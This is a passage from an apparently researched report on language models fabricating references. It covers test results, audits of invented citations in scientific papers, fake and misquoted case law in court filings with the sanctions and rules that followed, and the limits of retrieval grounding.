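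Two dermatology tests by overlapping teams come close to isolating the effect of web search. In the same week of December 2025, the teams asked ChatGPT-5.2 patients' questions, then asked it for "the specific external references used". In the rosacea test, search was off, so the model had consulted no external references, but it still gave some for all 20 questions. In several answers, between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references did not exist. In the scabies test, it again gave references for every question, and the checker found none fabricated, even under a wider definition of fabrication. Search could account for the difference, but the scabies team reported only that it used default settings, not whether ChatGPT searched.

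Xu and colleagues switched search on and off and found no consistent effect across their models. However, they switched on step-by-step reasoning along with search and reached the models through a third-party service, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots. The orthopaedic and open-fracture results at least show that having search available does not prevent bad references. A chatbot may not use search, or may still fill in details from memory.

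In most of these studies, models fabricated a larger share of references on obscure topics. Linardon and colleagues found that 6% of references were fabricated for major depression, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied much less. In neurocritical care, the rate across the three models was 6.7% for managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a subject with several large trials, and 50.0% for monitoring the brain with several instruments at once, which has no large trials. Both studies used few answers per topic, but their results fit the link between citation counts and recall described in the previous section.

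All ten models Naser tested fabricated more when he asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. In *GhostCite*, 27.61% of references dated 2000 were fabricated, rising to 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of that rise may come from models giving recent dates to the references they invent. Even so, Seifi and Seyfi probably found higher fabrication rates because they asked for papers from 2020 onwards.

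Studies differ on whether models make more errors when asked for longer lists of references. When Di Febo and colleagues asked for longer lists, of 11 to 22 references, ten of the 59 references (17%) were fabricated. All ten came after the eleventh reference, and none concerned an established topic. But the new prompt also restricted the list to clinical trials and cohort studies, so length was not the only change. Chen and colleagues found more wrong titles in lists of 15 than in lists of five, while Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30. A model probably runs out of papers it knows well sooner on a narrow topic than on a broad one. That would fit all three results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

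Finally, some of the variation comes from the scoring. Naser's software gave each reference up to 100 points for how closely it matched a database record and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 65 cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 28.9% to 14.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 45.3% to 16.7%. The lower figures are probably closer to the true rate of fabrication, because a model with web search separately classified 71 of 75 references scoring between the two thresholds as real. Many of the references counted as hallucinated were therefore real references cited with errors. At the lower threshold, the apparent decline from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 also shrinks from eight percentage points to less than four.

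### What an author might change

All these figures describe what models produce when someone asks for references. They do not apply to every chatbot answer, since Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not request them. The tests also measure references before any author has checked them. A careful author would look them up, correct some and delete others, while a hurried one might paste in the whole list, so only audits of published papers can show how many fabricated references reach publication.

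An author who only skims a model's reference list may not remove many of the fabricated references. Ettien and colleagues found that every fabricated title looked relevant to the request, but some of the real ones did not. An author who kept only the most relevant-looking titles could end up with a higher share of fabricated references than the original list had.

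## How many invented references reach published papers

Some authors delete invented references before they submit a paper, and editors and reviewers may catch others. Two large audits from 2026 estimate how many remain in the literature. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their rates for PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, differ by a factor of more than 20.

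### Flagging references one by one

Topaz and colleagues, who also ran the 26-model test described earlier, published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview, Topaz told 林 (2026) that he had the idea after a chatbot inserted an invented reference into a commentary he was polishing. He said he missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

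The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the audit tested the 97.1 million that had a suitable identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from a University of Minnesota research centre, describes the method. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the reference as printed. Where the two disagreed, filters removed likely false alarms, such as shortened titles. The software then searched four large databases (PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex) for the remaining titles. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an error if the title was real and only the identifier was wrong.

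The audit could flag the invented reference from earlier, "Hip Fracture Surgery at Weekends", if it carried a PubMed ID that led to a paper on dental braces. If the reference had no identifier, the audit would not test it.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. In a 2025 paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references tested were invented, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other types, but reviews tend to have longer reference lists, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

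The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably false alarms, which cannot explain the rise. If spread evenly over the period, they would come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, more than a third of the rate for 2023 (4 per 10,000) but a tiny part of the rate for the end of 2025 (51.3). Removing them would therefore make the rise proportionally steeper. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that it found. This is a bigger gap than the false alarms.

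### Estimating an excess

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that matched nothing in scholarly databases, and how far that share had risen since language models came into wide use. They did not try to identify which references were invented. Their 111 million references came from four archives. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and humanities) hold mainly preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth archive was PubMed Central, from which they took a 10% random sample.

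The researchers first searched two large indexes for every title and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or if several papers there cited a work with the same title.

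The remaining references included real works that the databases did not list. Their share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that level as a baseline and counted only the excess. As a made-up example, suppose an archive's papers contain a million references a month, of which 5,000 matched nothing before 2023 and 7,700 match nothing now. The estimate would be that 2,700 references a month, or 0.27%, are invented, but the method can't identify which ones.

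By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were invented was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four archives for all of 2025. This figure is approximate because the data stop in August, so the last four months are a projection, and because almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the estimate is based on the 10% sample.

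### Why the two rates differ

In the *Lancet* audit, the rate at the end of 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 51 references per paper, that is 0.01% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
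|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Single references with a mismatched identifier and a title in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles above the pre-2023 baseline |
| PubMed Central references covered | Only those with a suitable identifier | All those in a 10% sample of papers |
| Rate in PubMed Central | 0.01% (end of 2025) | 0.27% (August 2025) |
| What they miss | References without an identifier; any that the filters wrongly discard; real titles with invented authors | Real titles with invented authors; invented works that several papers already cite |
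| What they may overcount | Real works that the search failed to find | Real but poorly indexed works, if papers cite more of them than before |

Much of the difference probably arises because the *Lancet* audit tested only references with an identifier. Practical Neurology reports that this had to be a PubMed ID, while Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a DOI also qualified. Either way, the audit left out 28.5 million references, or 23%. Invented references are probably over-represented among these, since more than half of the invented references in the neurocritical care test described earlier had no identifier. The untested references would account for the whole gap if a little over 1% of them were invented. This is possible, since the rate on SSRN is higher, but neither audit measured the rate among untested references.

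A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers or PubMed Central add many of the identifiers automatically, by matching each reference to the closest record. If so, an invented reference enters the audit only when the software wrongly matches it to a real paper. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many invented titles came with the identifiers of unrelated papers.

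The estimate from Zhao and colleagues could also be too high. If the share of real but unmatched works had grown by 0.1 percentage points, that growth would account for more than a third of the 0.27% excess. Databases may not have indexed very recent works yet, for example, although the Google Scholar search should have found most of these. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because they matched titles leniently and ignored every other detail of the references.

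A third estimate also suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed a lot. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The company's tool screened about 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about one publication in 62, seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year, and checking more than 100 would probably have raised it. If the rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. The comparison with biomedicine is rough because the sample covered all subjects, but the *Lancet* audit still looks more reliable as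 a measure of the trend than of the total.

### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

Most affected papers contain very few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two. The other 246 papers had at least three each, which means they account for between 18% and 37% of all the invented references. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1. On SSRN, the share with half or more unmatched rose by 2 points, so heavily affected papers are more of a problem there.

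Spot checks are a poor defence when a paper has only one invented reference. A reviewer who looks up five references in a list of 40 has a one-in-eight chance of picking the invented one.

To find out who cites invented works, Zhao and colleagues gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented, based on the paper's date. They compared the papers citing these references with others from the same field and period. Before 2023, the citing papers' last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers than the comparison group on arXiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up, so the authors most likely to cite invented works were also the ones whose output had grown fastest. Rates of invented references were higher in social science and computer science, and among single authors and small teams.

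The analysis of who gets credited covers only arXiv papers. Names on invented references were 22.2% less likely than those on real ones to match any known author. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited on comparable real references, and they were somewhat more likely to be male names. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that chatbots suggested many of those too, in which case deleting every invented reference would leave most of the bias in place. However, inexperienced authors may favour famous work even without a chatbot, and this comparison did not match papers by their authors' experience.

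### Audits of single fields

Smaller audits can check every suspect paper by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. Software picked out references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv but whose titles matched nothing in four databases. The researchers then searched for the cited works manually, and counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper, or only a similar one that differed in at least two key details. In total, 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) had at least one hallucinated reference. The researchers stopped checking each paper once they had confirmed one, so the total number of hallucinated references is unknown.

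GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that they appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and that three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero's definition covers more than citations of non-existent works. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications and 27 as references with only some details corrupted.

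Denny and colleagues used the strictest test, which also required a reference to contain provably false information. Their 30 confirmed cases, described earlier, came from 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. The cases were in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected. They regard 30 as a minimum because they screened the references heavily before checking by hand.

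### What gets past moderators and reviewers

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The other 21.2% were in manuscripts that moderators may have turned down for quite different reasons, so this is not the rate at which anyone noticed a bad reference.

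Peer review seems to remove few of the invented references in the papers it lets through. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. But the sample contains only preprints that were eventually published, so it leaves out any manuscript that a journal rejected because of its references and no other journal accepted.

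Journals may well reject many manuscripts that contain invented references. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. The company's chief executive infers from this that publishers catch a large proportion of them, though journals would have rejected some of those submissions anyway. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find suspicious entries and then looks them up herself.

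In PubMed Central, the rate of invented references was highest in the least influential tenth of journals and lowest in the most influential tenth. It showed no clear trend across the journals in between.

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the invented works, and thinks many of the rest contain honest mistakes.

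### Did language models cause the rise?

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes may also have contributed to the rise. Invented references also existed before ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced one to papers dated 2019 and 2021.

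Indexing is easier to rule out as the main cause than gaps in the databases. Taking in more careless journals would have raised PubMed Central's rate, but not the rates on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Database gaps could affect all four archives, but they could not explain the jump from 20 to 275 papers at the computational linguistics conferences, where people had searched for each suspect reference by hand.

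Paper mills contribute to the problem. The *Lancet* audit found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. But mills are an unlikely source of papers at NeurIPS, or of one or two bad references in thousands of otherwise ordinary papers. Mills were also operating well before 2023, and the rate of unmatched references was stable during that time. Mills can use chatbots too, so evidence of a mill is not evidence against language models as the source of fabricated references.

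Other evidence links invented references to language models more directly. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. That correlation is moderate, and careless authors might both use chatbots more and check references less. In one case, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a garbled reference to his own preprint in a dental journal paper, and one of that paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that it came from a language model's suggestion.

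Publication delay may not fully explain when invented references began to rise. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so papers written with ChatGPT would start to appear in numbers from mid-2024. But preprints appear within days, and the steepest rise in their invented references began at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise lagged ChatGPT's release because AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically arrived later, but they did not test this.

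On this evidence, language models are the most likely main cause of the rise, but it is little help in working out how any one reference got into a paper. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent 2024 conference paper with its own entry in Google Scholar, and at least one published paper cites it. An author who copied that entry may never have used a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. These entries make invented works harder to detect, because a search for the title returns a result.

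Newer models may add fewer invented references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 test and found that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some others still did. The two large audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, too early to show whether published papers now contain fewer too.

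## Invented and misquoted authorities in court filings

An invented reference in a scientific paper may go unchallenged for years, but the opposing side in a court case has a reason to read a brief closely. When the opposing side or the judge finds an invented case, the court often describes the fabrication in a published decision. These decisions are the main evidence of how often fabricated citations reach courts.

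The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a suit against an airline in a New York federal court. The plaintiff's brief, written with ChatGPT, cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real appeals judge on its panel, and its citation belonged to a different case. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He attached *Varghese* to his decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then took in the text of the fake case and linked the citations inside it, which led to more fake cases. Both companies replaced the text with an image within a few days.

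### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of such decisions in April 2025, after finding little data on the problem for a class. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. By November 2026 he had collected 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

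Charlotin lists a decision if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some judges' own decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Courts rarely establish which tool a party used. Of the 50 entries for 13 to 26 January 2026, he describes the AI use only as "implied" in 42 and names a tool in two. Each decision counts as one entry, however many invented cases the brief contained.

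Most entries involve people representing themselves. The United States accounted for 1,058 of the cases by the start of June 2026, and about 60% of those involved self-represented litigants and about 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library.

The database grew quickly in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counts 712 cases in late December, about 90% of them decided that year. Charlotin was then adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September. In 2026 the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, when Robert's article appeared.

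The latest figures will probably rise. The database gained 1,622 cases between late December 2025 and November 2026, but the quarterly counts for 2026 add up to 1,390. If those counts cover the whole database, about 230 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he will presumably find more decisions from 2026 as well.

### Why the total is not a rate

An invented case enters the database only if someone notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He does not know how many briefs contain invented cases that nobody noticed, or how many people used AI and checked its work properly. The total therefore cannot show what share of court filings, or of AI-assisted filings, contains fabricated citations.

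Counts also differ depending on the search. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797. A separate British tracker, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected as well as confirmed ones.

Growth in the number of filings that courts identify as containing invented cases also doesn't show how much misuse has grown. Suppose people file 1,000 such briefs every year, and courts identify 50 of them in the first year and 150 in the second because more judges have started checking. The count triples although misuse has not changed. Detection probably did improve in 2025, because judges had heard of the problem by then and opposing lawyers had more reason to check once they learned that they could recover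 the cost of exposing fake cases. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that found the fake citations in their filing.

The fall in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, which fits the evidence that some recent models seldom fabricate scientific references. But judges may also have grown tired of writing about fake cases, and the count depends on one researcher, Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much". He doesn't consider the problem major, given how few cases he has found. But the low count is reassuring only if courts catch a large share of invented citations, and nobody has measured that share.

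### Who files them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data to study the lawyers involved. She looked up the 129 firms in 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. Half were solo practices, 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were bankruptcy, family and other matters where neither label fit.

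The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI products in six and Lexis's in three, so paying for a legal research tool does not remove the risk. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with such a tool in *United States v. Farris* (2026). The next section covers tests of these products.

Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so they might account for many of the cases even if their lawyers are no more careless than others. Pfefferkorn did not compare her sample with the share of court filings that come from small firms. Large firms might also have staff who catch the errors, or they might correct a brief before a judge has to write about it. Her figures show where the known cases come from, but not why. Five lawyers appeared more than once in her sample, including one with four cases in 30 days.

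In Canada, people representing themselves account for an even larger share. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 for phrases that judges use when they cannot find a cited case. He found 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals, involving at least 211 non-existent cases. Self-represented people had filed the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 decisions (78.4%). Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 decisions the court did not identify the fake citations, so the true number is probably well above 211. In 29 decisions the court did not establish that the cases came from AI. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but others could easily repeat his method.

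### Tests of models answering from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of how often models get the law wrong before anyone checks their answers, which court records cannot show. Four models, without search, were asked about randomly chosen federal cases. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as who wrote the opinion, to what the court had decided. GPT-4 did best but was wrong 58% of the time, and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. The models did better on Supreme Court decisions than on those of trial courts, much as models recall famous papers better than obscure ones. They also tended to accept false premises, for example when asked why a judge had dissented when the judge had not.

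These error rates come from questions about real cases, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would invent a case in a brief. The models tested are also long out of date. Naboulsi's 2026 experiment, described earlier, is closer to drafting because it measured fabricated citations in the answers. However, its overall figures combine case law with the other subjects, and it did not include the large commercial models that most lawyers use.

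### Real cases, false contents

Judges increasingly report errors that a simple lookup would miss. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the *Fletcher* brief. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real decisions and one to the opposing party's brief.

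| What the brief did | What the judges found | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990): "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices." | The quotation was fabricated | False quotation |
| Cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* (1983) as a decision reversing sanctions for lack of evidence of bad intent | The court in *Lewis* had affirmed the sanctions | Unsupported citation |
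| Cited *Edwards v. General Motors* (1998) on how appeals courts review sanctions imposed without notice or a hearing | *Edwards* does not mention a lack of notice or a hearing | Unsupported citation |
| Stated that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions | The opposing party had served one | False statement about the case record |

A hurried reader might miss the error in the first row. *Cooter & Gell* is a real Supreme Court decision about sanctions, and the brief gives the correct volume, page and year, so a search for the citation brings up the expected case. The quoted sentence sounds like something the Court might have written. To find the error, the reader has to open the opinion and search it for those words. The error in the second row is harder to find because there is no quotation to search for, and the reader must work out from the opinion what the court did.

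Deleting the quotation marks from a fabricated quotation does not make the citation accurate. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the citations were still unsupported.

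It is less clear that false quotations are replacing invented cases. Of Charlotin's 50 entries from January 2026, 47 include a fabricated authority and 23 include a false quotation or a misrepresented source, so invented cases were still the most common fault in the decisions he had found. But a court that has already failed to find a case has little need to check the rest of the brief for subtler errors, so the entries probably understate false quotations and misstated holdings. Elrod may well be right about the trend, although the evidence so far is mostly judges' experience.

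### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have made the same mistakes. One of the January entries concerns a decision of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in India, for which Charlotin lists a judge as the AI user and counts four fabricated cases. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised two federal judges in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Law.

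Invented citations in court orders are few but potentially more serious than those in briefs. An opponent can answer a brief before the judge rules, but an order takes effect when the judge issues it, and the losing party may have to appeal to get it corrected. Other lawyers may also cite the order, and with it the invented case. The legal databases now try to prevent this by not linking suspect citations. The precaution seems to have worked for *Varghese*. By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, in *Fletcher*, as an example of a fake.

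### How courts punish false citations

American courts have mostly relied on rules that predate chatbots. In federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. A judge can penalise a breach with fines, an order to pay the other side's fees, compulsory training or a referral for discipline. Nobody has to prove that AI wrote the filing, because the signer's duty is the same either way.

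In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 after she filed a brief containing false quotations in an appeal. Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so the court used an appellate rule on lawyers' conduct and its inherent power to punish abuse of the court. Her firm won the appeal, which challenged earlier sanctions against it. When the judges asked about the quotations, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges could not find the false quotations in the free databases she named. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been candid.

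The Sixth Circuit went further a month later in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, where Judge Bush (2026) listed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs from two Tennessee lawyers. Four separate briefs attributed the same quotation to a real case about lawyers' fees that does not contain it. On Westlaw, only the lawyers' own brief cited another case, *Berg v. Knox County*. The lawyers also cited a Supreme Court decision for the view that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false speech, although the main opinion had rejected such a general rule.

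The judges ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited, highlight the words they had quoted, and state whether they had used AI. The lawyers refused and called the order void. The court then made them pay the other side's full legal fees and twice its costs under Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals. Bush held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, even if a better argument might have succeeded. Rule 38 does not allow fines, so the court fined each lawyer $15,000 under its inherent power, which requires bad faith. As the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out, the court never decided whether the lawyers had used AI.

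Penalties for people without lawyers are usually lighter. In *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), Bloomberg Law found at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over the previous year. Six involved self-represented people, none of whom received a large fine. This seems fair, since many of them cannot afford a lawyer and have no reason to suspect that a well-formatted citation is invented. It also means that the group responsible for most of the known cases has the least reason to fear sanctions.

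### Rules that make filers vouch for their citations

Some courts have written the duty to check into their rules. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, required everyone who signs a filing to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to both lawyers and self-represented people. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The day it adopted the rule, the court also barred Florida's local courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because these had come to vary from court to court. New York's new Part 161 instead addresses people who use AI, who must understand its limits and make sure that their filings are accurate and cite no fictitious authority, according to the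 NY Daily Record (2026).

Florida's wording clearly covers fabricated citations and probably covers corrupted ones. It is less certain whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the brief gives the right volume and page but misstates the holding, and the rule does not define the phrase. A separate part of the rule requires "good grounds" for the document, but only to the best of the signer's knowledge, so a person who trusted a chatbot's account of a case might still satisfy it.

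Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose AI use. Macintosh Zheng's more basic objection is that a person who does not know that chatbots invent cases will sign the certificate in good faith. A judge who learns that AI was used still has to look up the cases. A certificate might help if it prompted people to check their citations or showed them how, but signing a form does neither by itself.

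### Do sanctions or certificates work?

The evidence that existing rules deter fabricated citations is weak. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. Following a public consultation, it concluded that the existing rules were enough to deter misuse and dropped the proposal. In *Fletcher*, Judge Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse but still considered the existing rules adequate to punish it. Because similar cases kept coming, Judge Bush concluded in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

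That reasoning is understandable but not conclusive, because AI use was growing quickly at the same time and there might have been even more cases without the fines. The fall in 2026 is also inconclusive, since it coincided with both larger penalties and better models, and it began before Florida's rule took effect.

One rough test of whether sanctions deter lawyers is whether lawyers improved more than people representing themselves, since lawyers face heavier penalties and can lose their licences. Pfefferkorn's download from October 2025 had 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people, so lawyers made up about 42%. By June 2026 their share was still about 40%. This gives little sign that the threat of sanctions was making lawyers more careful, though sanctions could have had some effect if lawyers had taken up AI faster than self-represented people. A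 better test would check random samples of filings from similar courts with and without a certification rule.

Individual cases show that a penalty does not always change behaviour. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had been sanctioned in June 2025 for reckless conduct in another case, and her firm had promised the court that it was taking measures to improve. While the appeals in *Whiting* were still being briefed, a federal trial court suspended one of the lawyers for five years for lying to it. These are extreme examples, and lawyers whom sanctions deterred would not appear among them.

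Some judges now require filers to prove that they checked their citations. In January 2026 a federal judge in Montana ordered a self-represented plaintiff to file hard copies of every authority he cited. This would immediately expose a fabricated case, since there would be nothing to copy, and would let the judge check quotations against the real text. A misstated holding could still get through unless someone read the copy. The requirement also takes time and money from honest filers, which may be why these judges have imposed it only after finding a problem.

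## Retrieval grounding and where it fails

Some lawyers who filed false citations had used AI products from Westlaw or Lexis, which search databases of real cases before they answer. Searching first is called retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model is much less likely to invent a case when its prompt contains a real one. It can still cite an irrelevant case, misread a relevant one or add a claim from its training data.

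### From question to citation

The software first cuts its documents into short passages, often of about 100 tokens, and builds an index of them. Some indexes store keywords, while others store an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software scores the passages against it, copies the best few into the prompt, and adds an instruction to answer from them and cite them by number. It can then replace each number with the stored reference, so the model doesn't have to write out the authors or the year.

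The table shows these steps for the question "How soon should a 75-year-old with a broken hip have surgery?" The answer should come from the invented paper by Okafor and Lindqvist.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The software turns the question into a search | The user types "hip operation", and the search returns papers on planned hip replacements |
| Index | The search covers the relevant papers | The paper is behind a paywall, so the index lacks its full text |
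| Ranking | The best evidence comes first | A retracted paper uses almost the same words as the question and comes first |
| Prompt | The software copies in the passages that matter | It includes the passage with the result but omits the one with the age limit |
| Drafting | The model reports what the passages contain | It adds from memory that early surgery also shortens hospital stays |
| Citation | Each claim gets the number of its source | The added claim gets the paper's number too |

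Searching by similarity can fail when a question has a false premise. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered a real case by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order.

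Similarity scores also don't reflect whether a decision still stands. In a test run, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and has not itself been overruled. The Shepard's citator gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol, so a lawyer who checked only the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

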